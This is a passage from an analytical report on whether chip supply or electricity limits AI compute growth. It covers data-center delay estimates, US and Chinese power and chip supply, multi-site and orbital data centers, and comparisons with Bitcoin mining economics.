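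Both errors would make delays look more common than they were. If builders were working on another 10 gigawatts that Sightline had missed, the total would be 22 gigawatts, with 15 under construction, and the share not started would fall from 58% to 32%. If the 7 unstarted gigawatts were never realistic, they shouldn't count as 2026 capacity, and the share would fall to zero. Some of the 15 gigawatts could still open late.

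Knuhtsen and colleagues give examples of unrealistic proposals. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Cloudburst, in Texas, planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus with only 50 megawatts due in 2026, yet some public estimates counted the whole campus for that year. One such mistake adds 1.15 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of Sightline's total.

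They also say that the two largest hyperscalers had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for their own use. Because large sites take years to build, this supports their first objection only if much of that capacity was due in 2026. But 5 gigawatts for the whole country does look low, because Amazon and Microsoft together added 5.8 gigawatts worldwide in a recent twelve-month period.

SemiAnalysis barely changed its own forecast of what would be built in North America by the end of 2026. Over six months, it revised its estimate by about 1% for what hyperscalers would build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation. These small revisions show that SemiAnalysis hadn't found many unexpected delays, but the forecast could still have been wrong from the start.

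SemiAnalysis also competes with Sightline for customers, and it judges its own forecasts generously. It counts its forecast that the cloud company CoreWeave will have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 as a success, but as of June the forecast only matched CoreWeave's own target.

Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that some projects are late and describe three in detail:

| Project | Original plan | What happened | Main causes |
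|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW running in mid-December | Late suppliers, slow installation of cooling and electrical equipment |
| Core Scientific, for CoreWeave | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Several buildings in Denton, Texas, had no chillers in late October | Permits, redesign for GB200 racks, weather |
| Oracle and Stack, New Mexico | Start of operations in late 2026 | First power expected in 2029 | Air permits, gas pipeline |

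Only the New Mexico project was waiting mainly for a source of power. Construction and equipment caused much of the delay in the other two, so they wouldn't have opened on time even if the grid had spare electricity. Counting all three delays as evidence of a power shortage would exaggerate the shortage.

The New Mexico project also shows that solving one power problem can expose another. The developer planned two on-site gas plants and asked the state to treat each as a minor source of pollution, which meant emitting less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state had refused to let the supply pipeline cross state land. In May federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline's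 route. Oracle still told investors in June that it would start delivering capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected no power at the site until 2029.

Large companies can usually get around such problems. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and one transformer part takes three to five. But hyperscalers hold land in many places, order equipment before they start building, and pay deposits to keep their place in line. Some buy Chinese transformers. Newer developers have less money and experience, so they face more of the delays.

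On balance, SemiAnalysis has the better argument about the headline. Sightline's figures don't show that half of the capacity really due in 2026 was late, though they may describe the less certain projects fairly well. The best test of both firms' forecasts would be to compare what was running at each site on December 31 with what each firm had expected in the spring.

### Which limit the evidence favors in each year

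In 2024, chips limited the world's total AI compute. The four largest accelerator designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of that year, so almost none was left for additional accelerators. Power limited the size of a single cluster, and it held back companies like Meta whose buildings didn't suit the new racks. Buyers in a hurry, such as xAI, could rent gas turbines and get by with a small grid connection.

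Chips probably still limited the growth of AI compute in 2025, but power came closer to being the limit. Packaging was the scarcest part of the chip supply at the start of the year, and memory was at the end. Musk's 2024 forecast came true for Microsoft, which by November had chips it couldn't run, but not for the industry as a whole, since the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. Microsoft's unused chips still reduced the amount of compute in use, because a company with spare powered space could have run them immediately. The most valuable improvement that autumn may have been getting chips to buildings that had power for them.

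The evidence that chips were the limit was strongest in early 2026. TSMC was short of 3-nanometer wafers, memory prices had tripled, and SemiAnalysis had changed its mind about data centers. A hyperscaler with sites in many states was probably waiting for chips, while a landlord in Santa Clara or northern Virginia was waiting for power from the utility. In China, chips were the limit throughout these years. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China was the best in the world at adding generating capacity and would probably lead in gigawatt-scale data centers if American export controls didn't keep the chips out.

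Orders for chips and memory in late 2026 showed little sign that chips had outgrown the power available to run them, as Musk had predicted they would by then. In October, SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and ASML expected to fall short of demand for its machines through 2028. If companies had been accumulating unused accelerators, they would probably have tried to postpone some of their orders.

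That makes chips the more likely limit in late 2026 too, though this is less certain than it was for the spring. Buyers sign contracts for chips well ahead, so in a power shortage, unused chips could pile up in warehouses for months before chipmakers noticed. Getting approval for new sites had also become harder in Texas and northern Virginia, though that mostly affects data centers that would open later. Estimates of the world's running capacity are too rough to help. They range from 26 to 68 gigawatts, and that gap is larger than the power needed to run a year's output of AI chips.

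## Is electricity short everywhere or only in some places?

Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.5% of the world total of 31,779 TWh, a figure from the energy think tank Ember cited in Argus' *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

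World electricity demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That increase was more than all the electricity data centers used. It equals an average of 97 gigawatts over the year, while the AI chips sold that year would draw about 15 gigawatts of facility power.

Estimates of data centers' electricity use differ. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body, puts this use at 788 TWh in 2025, up 130 TWh in a year. Even by that estimate, data centers accounted for only 15% of the growth in electricity demand.

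A worldwide shortage of energy is therefore unlikely to be limiting AI compute now, but this could change within a few years. If chip sales, measured by power, doubled every year from 15 gigawatts in 2025, the chips sold in 2028 would need 120 gigawatts. The IEA expects world electricity consumption to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, which is equivalent to adding only about 126 gigawatts of continuous power each year.

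Local shortages are common because AI chips are concentrated in a few places and electricity is hard to move. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. If 70% of the chips sold in 2025 went to the United States, they need 10.5 gigawatts there. American electricity use averages about 500 gigawatts, and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of close to 2% in 2026, or about 10 gigawatts. A year's new AI chips could therefore use all of the American growth, but only about a sixth of the world's. Utilities may be able to add more power than this, though, because growth in consumption counts only the power they delivered.

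The war in Iran showed how separate electricity markets are. The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply in 2026. In the second quarter, average wholesale electricity prices were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, but almost unchanged in the United States. In Australia, which had plenty of renewable power and new batteries, prices were about 45% lower.

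### China has the power but not the chips

China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Much of that was solar, which on average produces far less than its rated capacity, so output is a better measure of new supply. China's solar output rose by 336 TWh in 2025, more than in the rest of the world combined, according to Ember figures in Zawya (2026). That increase is equivalent to an average of 38 gigawatts over the year.

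Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is growing from a much smaller base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The Ascends are also much weaker, so Huawei's 2026 output will equal the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million.

Running all those Ascends would take little of China's electricity. They would need 2 to 5 gigawatts of facility power, based on Epoch AI's estimates of power use for Huawei chips at two sites in Inner Mongolia. That is at most about an eighth of the year's growth in solar output.

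A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is holding Huawei back in 2026. Epoch AI expects only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips to use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, about 430,000 depend mainly on foreign HBM stockpiled before American export controls, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends with optical cables, while Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, 312 megawatts of power for AI hardware can run either of these:

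| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 2,154 | 520 |
| Accelerators | 155,000 | 200,000 |
| Hardware cost | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Computing power, in H100s | about 350,000 | about 160,000 |

The last row assumes that an Ascend 910C does about 0.8 times the work of an H100, as Epoch AI's figures imply, and that a Blackwell GPU does 2.27 times the work of an H100. To match the Nvidia data center, Huawei's customer would need about 690 megawatts and 440,000 Ascends. China can easily find the extra 380 megawatts, but 440,000 is slightly more 910Cs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. Making up for weaker chips by linking more of them also takes more memory, which China is short of.

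Some Chinese data centers pay less than half of American electricity rates, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Particle.news' *Cheap Power From China’s Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race*. But the CloudMatrix needs 2.2 times as much power for the same work, so its electricity bill for each computation would be about the same as in America.

### What the comparison can and can't show

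Export controls reduced China's access to chips and chipmaking tools without reducing its electricity. This is close to the best evidence for identifying a limit, which is an outside change in the supply of one input. If power were the scarcer input, losing some chips would have made little difference, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that executives at Chinese AI companies blame a shortage of compute for slowing their work. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work.

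Several other things differ between the two countries:

- Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies also lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. More chips might therefore raise compute by less than the shortage suggests.
- Some of the scarcity is Beijing's choice. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese customers may use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China under one set of rules, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to operations abroad.
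- Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascends even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.
- Local governments promote data centers as industrial policy, so they may have built more than customers wanted. Racks in the Horinger area of Inner Mongolia are only about 76% occupied, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Empty racks are what one would expect from a chip shortage, but weak demand could also explain them.

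Large chip imports would be a good test of whether chips or electricity limits China's AI compute. CFR, an American think tank, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would draw about 5 gigawatts of facility power. If China had them running within months, that would confirm chips had been the limit.

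The comparison shows that plentiful electricity isn't enough to give a country a lot of AI compute. It is much weaker evidence about what limits AI compute in America. American companies can buy the chips that China can't, but they were short of those chips too in 2026, so their trouble with grid connections doesn't mean power is the main limit there. Epoch AI expects the weakness of Huawei's chips to matter more by 2028, relative to the company's memory shortage. Chinese data centers would then need more power for the same work, which could eventually use up some of the country's electricity advantage.

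### Where capacity has gone

Companies can ease a local power shortage by building elsewhere, as in the earlier two-region example. The table lists some of the main sites. Its figures for Inner Mongolia are IT power, and the others are probably facility power.

| Site | Running in 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 0.3 GW in April | 1.2 GW |
| Huawei, Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 0.17 GW | 0.35 GW in early 2028 |
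| VNET, Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 0.22 GW | 0.70 GW in late 2027 |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | – | About 1 GW, partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | – | 1 GW, on a campus planned for 5 GW |
| Stargate Norway, Narvik | – | 0.23 GW, announced in 2025 |

Epoch AI reports the capacity running at Abilene and, in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the figures for VNET. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes DeepSeek's project based on Bloomberg's reporting, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the project.

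The price of power explains only part of this pattern. A one-gigawatt data center's electricity costs $526 million a year, and halving that would cut the center's total annual cost, including chips, by only about 2.5%. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that building and running a 100-megawatt data center costs about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, though nobody had yet built one that large in the UAE to test the estimate.

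The Nordic countries have cheap hydropower and a cool climate, but their electricity surplus may be shrinking. Wholesale prices in Sweden and Finland were negative in about 6% of hours in the first half of 2025 and 2% a year later. The IEA attributes the fall to more flexible supply and demand. Data centers there have fewer hours of nearly free power as a result.

### What stops companies from moving

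Distance causes delay, but most AI work can tolerate it. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometer of optical fiber, so a round trip of 1,000 kilometers each way takes at least 10 milliseconds. A round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi, which are about 11,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 110 milliseconds.

Training doesn't involve users, so the delay in reaching them doesn't matter. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice an extra tenth of a second. Voice conversation is more sensitive to delay, and an AI agent that sends 100 requests to a distant computer, one at a time, loses 11 seconds. China locates its data centers partly according to these differences. VNET says its Ulanqab campus handles training requests, while Huawei and three telecom companies are building at Wuhu to give faster answers to users in nearby Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing,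 according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI says its Abu Dhabi site could serve people within 2,000 miles, about half the world's population, Informa Connect reports. A round trip over that distance takes at least 32 milliseconds.

Law and security can matter more than distance. American companies need their government's permission to export advanced chips to the UAE, and that permission depends partly on whether the chips will be safe there. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, which drew on a tour of a data center owned by the Emirati AI company G42, found no reason to doubt G42's claim to match American commercial security standards. But it questioned whether those standards would keep out state-backed hackers in either country as AI becomes more capable.

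Data laws mainly affect the use of AI models with customers' information. The European Union, for example, lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data stay adequately protected. A bank may therefore insist on a European data center even if the model it uses was trained in Texas.

Financing and labor also favor established locations. The IEA says technology companies can no longer fund the buildout from their own balance sheets, so they depend on investors' confidence in AI and in each project. Skilled workers are scarce in the Gulf, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, and the UAE offers long-term visas and low taxes to attract them.

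The Gulf's largest new problem is war. Baker Institute (2026) reports that Iran retaliated against American-operated data centers in the region, among many other targets, but still expects the Gulf to remain important in AI. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, but could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

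Even a small risk of attack can cancel out the benefit of cheap energy. If a gigawatt of AI compute costs $50 billion and has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year. That is almost as much as its electricity would cost in the United States, so even free power elsewhere would barely make up for the risk.

### Training one model at many sites

Companies can spread the training of the largest models across distant sites instead of drawing all the power in one place, even though the chips constantly exchange results. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) works out what this would take for a run using 10 gigawatts. Its summary mentions a dozen sites, but its detailed example has 23, each beside a gas plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometers of fiber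 would connect the sites in a ring.

The example relies on data parallelism, which works as follows:

1. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes part of a large batch of training data.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list of how much to change each of the model's parameters.
3. The sites pass their gradients around the ring until all of them have the combined result.
4. Every site makes the same changes to its copy and starts on the next batch.

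Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Very large batches bring diminishing returns, so Epoch AI limited each batch to 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. The sites must exchange gradients in less than about 250 milliseconds per update to add no more than 5% to the training time.

Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the gradients takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, there are 1.15 quadrillion bits to send, and a connection of 6 petabits (quadrillion bits) a second needs 192 milliseconds:

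24 + 192 = 216 milliseconds

A network carrying six petabits a second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but it would be affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1% of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, excluding $150 billion for Nvidia racks.

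Companies have already done this on a smaller scale. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Google has trained models across several campuses. Training over the ordinary internet is much harder. With a typical company connection of 10 gigabits a second, sites could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters.

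The power supply is the weaker part of the example. Epoch AI used spare capacity at gas plants as a rough guide to where power might be available, and says these plants probably couldn't supply that much. Some now operate only when local demand peaks, and a data center next door would have to cut back at those times. If each of the 23 sites shut down for 22 hours a year, all at different times, and the others waited for it, the run would be idle for 506 hours a year, or 6%. It would be better to continue without the missing site, which provides only about a twenty-third of the computing power.

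Epoch AI still expects companies to build larger single sites first, because more sites mean more permits, more network failures and more complicated software. A single site can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Beyond about 10 gigawatts, however, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several sites of up to a few gigawatts each. One reason is that utilities are wary of building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Another is that even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

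So far, companies have mostly done what Epoch AI expected. A year after the study, Colossus 2 had passed a gigawatt of IT power at one site, and Microsoft was planning to link data centers in different regions. If a utility can't supply 10 gigawatts in one place, a training run may be more complicated, but a company can still do it across many sites with a few hundred megawatts each if it has enough chips to fill them.

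### Data centers in orbit

The most extreme way to avoid a local power shortage is to put data centers in orbit. In a suitable orbit, a satellite is almost always in sunlight and needs no grid connection, land or batteries for the night. It has no outside air or water for cooling, so it needs large radiators to send its heat into space.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas et al., 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's design for running AI chips on solar-powered satellites. The example design has 81 satellites carrying Google's TPUs within a kilometer of a central point and exchanging data by laser. A solar panel in orbit could produce up to eight times as much electricity over a year as one on the ground. In radiation tests, the TPU's memory was the most sensitive part, but it showed errors only after more than twice the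 dose expected over five years. Google planned to launch two test satellites with the company Planet by early 2027.

The Google researchers expect launch prices to fall to about $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, the yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of capacity, not including the cost of the satellites, would be roughly comparable to that of a kilowatt of power for a data center on Earth.

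SpaceX has much larger plans. When it bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk said that launching a million tons of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually, at 100 kilowatts per ton. He expected orbit to become the cheapest place for AI compute within two or three years.

At Musk's ratio, a gigawatt of equipment weighs 10,000 tons. The next table spreads the cost of launching it over five years and compares that with the earlier estimate of about $1.5 billion a year for the building and electricity a gigawatt needs on the ground. The higher launch price in the table is roughly what SpaceX advertises for a full load on its Falcon Heavy rocket.

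| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per gigawatt | Per year over five years | Left for the satellites, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $15 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| $200 | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

At $1,500 a kilogram, the launch alone costs twice as much as the building and electricity that a data center in orbit replaces. At $200, orbit is cheaper if the panels, radiators and other non-chip parts cost less than $5.5 billion per gigawatt. Even free launches and satellites would save only about 13% of the total, because the chips cost $10 billion a year on the ground or in orbit. Losing more than about 13% of the computing to broken chips that nobody could repair would cancel that saving.

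Careful analysts can disagree because the result is so sensitive to these assumptions. In Forethought's median scenario, orbital data centers become cheaper than those on Earth. SemiAnalysis considers them feasible, but not before 2028, and even in its optimistic scenario their cost only approaches that of data centers on the ground. Both forecasts have little evidence behind them, since nobody has yet built an orbital data center of even a few megawatts.

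Data centers in orbit could still be worthwhile if they cost more than those on the ground, because a company with no other source of power would earn nothing from its chips. But permits and grid connections would have to become scarce almost everywhere on Earth, and SpaceX's own plans suggest that they haven't. Musk aims to add 6 to 8 gigawatts of data centers on the ground in 2027, and by July 2026 the company had 69 gas turbines, with over 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, at its plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

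## What does Bitcoin mining show about compute that depends on cheap power?

The price of electricity largely determines where Bitcoin mining machines run and when they switch off. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and a worldwide network of computers records its payments in batches called blocks. Mining machines make trillions of guesses, called hashes, at a number that completes the next block. The first miner to find one receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus small fees. The network is designed to add 144 blocks a day, so all miners together earn about 450 new bitcoins a day, however many machines they run.

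The software maintains that rate by adjusting the difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block. In November 2026, miners found 2,016 blocks in 13 days instead of the intended 14, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Each machine then earned about 7% fewer bitcoins for the same number of guesses. A miner who doubles their machines earns almost twice as much, but if all miners do so, none earns more.

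### When a miner switches off a machine

Someone who already owns a machine should run it as long as it earns more than its electricity costs:

revenue per hash > energy per hash × price of electricity

Miners measure computing speed in terahashes (trillions of hashes) or petahashes (thousands of terahashes) per second. A petahash per second earned about $25.70 a day on November 30, 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026). A machine that uses one joule per terahash needs one kilowatt to reach that speed, or 24 kilowatt-hours a day. The highest electricity price it can pay, in dollars per kilowatt-hour, is therefore

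25.70 ÷ (24 × joules per terahash)

The table applies this to a new machine, Bitmain's Antminer S23 Hydro, and to an old one with the average efficiency of the machines that the mining company Hut 8 (2024) owned before an upgrade. The last column uses the October 1 revenue of $40.24, from *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026).

| Machine | Joules per terahash | Stops above, November 30 | Stops above, October 1 |
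|---|---|---|---|
| New | 9.5 | $113 per MWh | $176 per MWh |
| Old | 31.7 | $34 per MWh | $53 per MWh |

At $60 per megawatt-hour, the new machine should run but not the old one. Cooling and staff costs lower all these limits a little.

Shutdowns are partly self-correcting. Miners switched off machines in early November, and the mining difficulty fell by 9.13% on November 14. Each remaining machine then earned 10% more bitcoins.

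Many miners are paying close to the highest electricity price they can afford. The Bitcoin network used electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, or 22 gigawatts on average, according to a preliminary Cambridge estimate in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. At late November 2026 prices, miners together earn about $9.7 billion a year. If they still use as much electricity, they lose money when it costs more than $51 per megawatt-hour on average.

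### Following cheap power

Miners can make money from electricity that few others can use. A wind farm behind a full transmission line sometimes has to stop its turbines, so it may sell power to a miner next door for $20 per megawatt-hour. Even the old machine can run profitably at that price. Some miners set up at oil wells without pipelines, where they generate electricity from gas that drillers would otherwise burn off.

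The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed companies with about half of the Bitcoin network's computing power. Renewables supplied 42.6% of their electricity and natural gas 38.2%, according to Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*. Those shares don't show how much of that power would otherwise have been wasted.

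Miners can also move quickly. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* (2026) reports that China's 2021 mining ban forced a substantial part of the world's mining to relocate. Mining difficulty fell but passed its old record in less than a year, though some of the recovery came from new machines. Moving is easy because an S23 weighs 13.5 kilograms and miners can work anywhere with power, cooling and an internet connection.

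In Texas, miners can earn money by switching off. The grid operator, ERCOT, pays some large customers to be ready to cut their demand at short notice, and miners can also profit by selling back power they have contracted to buy. Suppose a miner has a contract to buy power at $40 per megawatt-hour and the market price jumps to $1,000. Running a new machine earns $73 per megawatt-hour after the cost of power, while selling the power back earns $960. An AI company would have less reason to sell at $1,000, because chips that earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt bring in about $1,140 to $1,370 per megawatt-hour.

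### Machines can be scarce in mining too

Cheap power isn't always enough to make someone buy a machine. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2021) used bitcoin's dollar price to predict the network's total computing power. When the price rises, each machine earns more, so miners buy new ones. The added competition limits revenue per hash by pushing it back down until a new machine only covers its cost. The model forecast computing power accurately, and the paper found that miners had spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment.

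When bitcoin's price falls, miners stop buying machines long before they switch off the ones they own. MiningStore's *Bitmain Antminer S23 Hydro 580th* lists the new machine at $15,500. At late-November revenue, it would earn about $5,400 a year and use $2,900 of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Even if revenue per hash stopped falling, the machine would take six years to pay for itself, so few miners would want one at that price, but anyone who already had one should keep it running because it would earn more than its electricity costs.

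Competition can push revenue down to that limit only if miners can get machines. In 2021, when bitcoin's price was high and chips were short worldwide, manufacturers couldn't make enough machines, so the supply of machines limited mining more than electricity did. Warren's *Notes on Mining and ASICs Markets* models a market like this as a pairing of sellers with buyers.

Cheap power still helps when mining machines are scarce, because it lets a miner pay more for them. An S23 costs about $1,450 a year less to run at $30 per megawatt-hour than at $60. But miners competing for scarce machines bid up the price, so much of that saving goes to the manufacturers. The same happens when AI companies compete for accelerators.

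### How AI differs

Electricity makes up 80% of miners' cash operating expenses, according to the Cambridge report, but those expenses exclude the cost of the machines. If the 80% share holds for an S23 that uses $2,900 of electricity a year, the machine's cash expenses are about $3,600 a year. Spreading its price over five years adds $3,100 a year, which reduces electricity's share to 43% of the total. At the $15 per terahash that Hut 8 paid for an earlier model, the share would be 54%. For AI, electricity's share is about 5%. Halving the price of electricity would therefore cut a miner's total costs by 22% to 27% and an AI company's by about 2.5%.

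Mining also tolerates interruptions better than AI training does. Each guess is independent, so a machine that stops for an hour loses only that hour's revenue. If some of the chips in an AI training run stop unexpectedly, the run can lose all the work since the last saved copy, and thousands of other chips may have to wait.

AI also needs much better networks than Bitcoin mining does. The S23 has an ordinary Ethernet port that carries at most 100 megabits a second. IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) reports that IREN, a former mining company, delayed a revenue target by at least a month because Microsoft required a network upgrade at the company's Texas data center.

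Bitcoin mining differs from AI compute most in the value of extra output. More mining makes the network harder to attack, but it doesn't produce more coins. Ma, Gans and Tourky show in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* that, for a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources miners use. Adjusting the difficulty doesn't reduce that use and affects only how long payments take to process.

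If AI companies double their compute, they can serve more customers or train better models. The price of each computation may fall, but no rule fixes the industry's total revenue. One gigawatt of AI compute is expected to earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, a little more than the whole Bitcoin network earns.

### What AI companies pay for a miner's connection

Miners have begun to turn their sites over to AI. They can't reuse their machines, because mining moved from GPUs to chips that can only mine, a shift EPRI dates to 2013. They can offer land, substations and grid connections instead.

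Core Scientific (2026) rents out powered space, and its tenants bring their own chips. IREN (2026) buys the chips itself and sells computing. The table compares their contracts to mining Bitcoin on new S23 machines at November 30 revenue.

| Business | Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining on new machines | None | $1.0 million |
| Core Scientific, all space in use | 485 MW for over $700 million a year | $1.4 million |
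| Core Scientific, space for AMD | About 530 MW for over $14 billion in 15 years | $1.8 million |
| IREN, computing for Nvidia | 60 MW for $3.4 billion in 5 years | $11 million |
| IREN, recent three-year contracts | Price per megawatt of IT power | Over $20 million |

Core Scientific's rents work out to about $165 to $200 per megawatt-hour if tenants use their full capacity all year, while the newest mining machine, the S23, earns $113. But much of the rent pays for the building, because AI servers need far more cooling and backup equipment than mining machines do. If the building costs $1 million per megawatt a year and tenants pay for their own electricity, the rent leaves $0.4 million to $0.8 million per megawatt. A miner who already owns S23s makes about $0.5 million after paying $60 per megawatt-hour for electricity, so renting to AI companies isn't always much better than mining with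 them. Renting is clearly better for owners of older machines, which lose money at that electricity price.

IREN earns much more per megawatt because its price includes the chips. It expects the recent contracts to repay the cost of the chips in about two years, which leaves the third year's income for buildings, interest and profit. IREN also takes more risk. It plans to invest about $15 billion in its 2027 fiscal year and hasn't found funding for $6 billion of it, according to *IREN Aktie* (2026).

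IREN and Core Scientific are both giving up mining machines they have already paid for. IREN cut its mining capacity from 45.3 to 8.8 exahashes (millions of terahashes) a second in a year. It also wrote off $639 million in its 2026 fiscal year, mostly because it was retiring mining hardware. In December 2025, Core Scientific planned to leave mining by 2028, but it now expects to leave by the end of 2026, according to Ng (2026), in *Core Scientific to quit Bitcoin mining by year-end as AI business surges*.

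These decisions show that AI companies can outbid miners for a grid connection. They are weaker evidence that connections limit AI, because AI companies can pay so much more per megawatt-hour that they would outbid miners even if connections were easy to get. Mining had also become less profitable. Core Scientific blamed low bitcoin prices and record-low mining revenue, among other things, when it wrote off $266.5 million of mining assets in early 2026. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said in May that the bottleneck was "delivered data center and GPU capacity", which includes both power and chips.

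Bitcoin mining's 22 gigawatts could in principle power all the AI chips sold in 2025, which need about 15. But some mining sites are too small or remote, or have power for only part of the day, and others are in countries where American companies can't install advanced chips.

So far, the change is much smaller. The Bitcoin network's computing power in November 2026 was 8% below its level a year earlier, the first yearly fall since China's ban. If power use fell by the same share, miners released less than 2 gigawatts, and not all of that went to AI. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) predicts that state-backed miners will replace the American companies that are leaving. They would probably mine in other countries, which would leave the American grid connections free for AI.

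### When AI would resemble mining

AI would depend on cheap electricity the way mining does if chips became so cheap that power made up most of the cost. A gigawatt's electricity costs $526 million a year. For that to be half of the total, everything else would also have to cost $526 million a year, or $2.6 billion over five years. Dylan Patel estimates $50 billion per gigawatt, so costs would have to fall by 95%, to slightly below the price of new mining machines, which is about $2.8 billion per gigawatt.

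Cheap chips alone wouldn't lower costs that far. Even if chips were free, electricity would be only a third of the total cost in a building that costs $1 billion a year per gigawatt. AI companies would also need cheaper buildings, closer to the simple sheds that many miners use. Still, nearly all the cost would go toward generating electricity, delivering it to the chips and removing the heat, so in that broader sense power would dominate.

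Old chips could reach this point sooner, because their owners have already paid for them. If a glut of newer chips cut an H100's rent to the roughly 10 cents an hour its electricity costs, owners would switch off H100s where electricity was expensive and keep them running where it was cheap, as miners do.

The chips would also have to be plentiful. If automated factories could make them cheaply but couldn't make enough, customers would still pay high prices to rent computing, so owners would keep their chips running even when electricity was expensive.

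## Which limit do forecasts to 2030 expect?

Chips or power can limit AI compute only if customers want more of it than companies can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. Most forecasts for the rest of the decade assume that demand will stay ahead of supply, but they disagree about what will limit supply.

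### How fast demand grows

Epoch AI estimated supply by assuming that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. A chip can calculate and move data in and out of memory at the same time, so Epoch AI counted only the slower of the two. It then lowered the result to match 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

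The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical of coding agents, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million.

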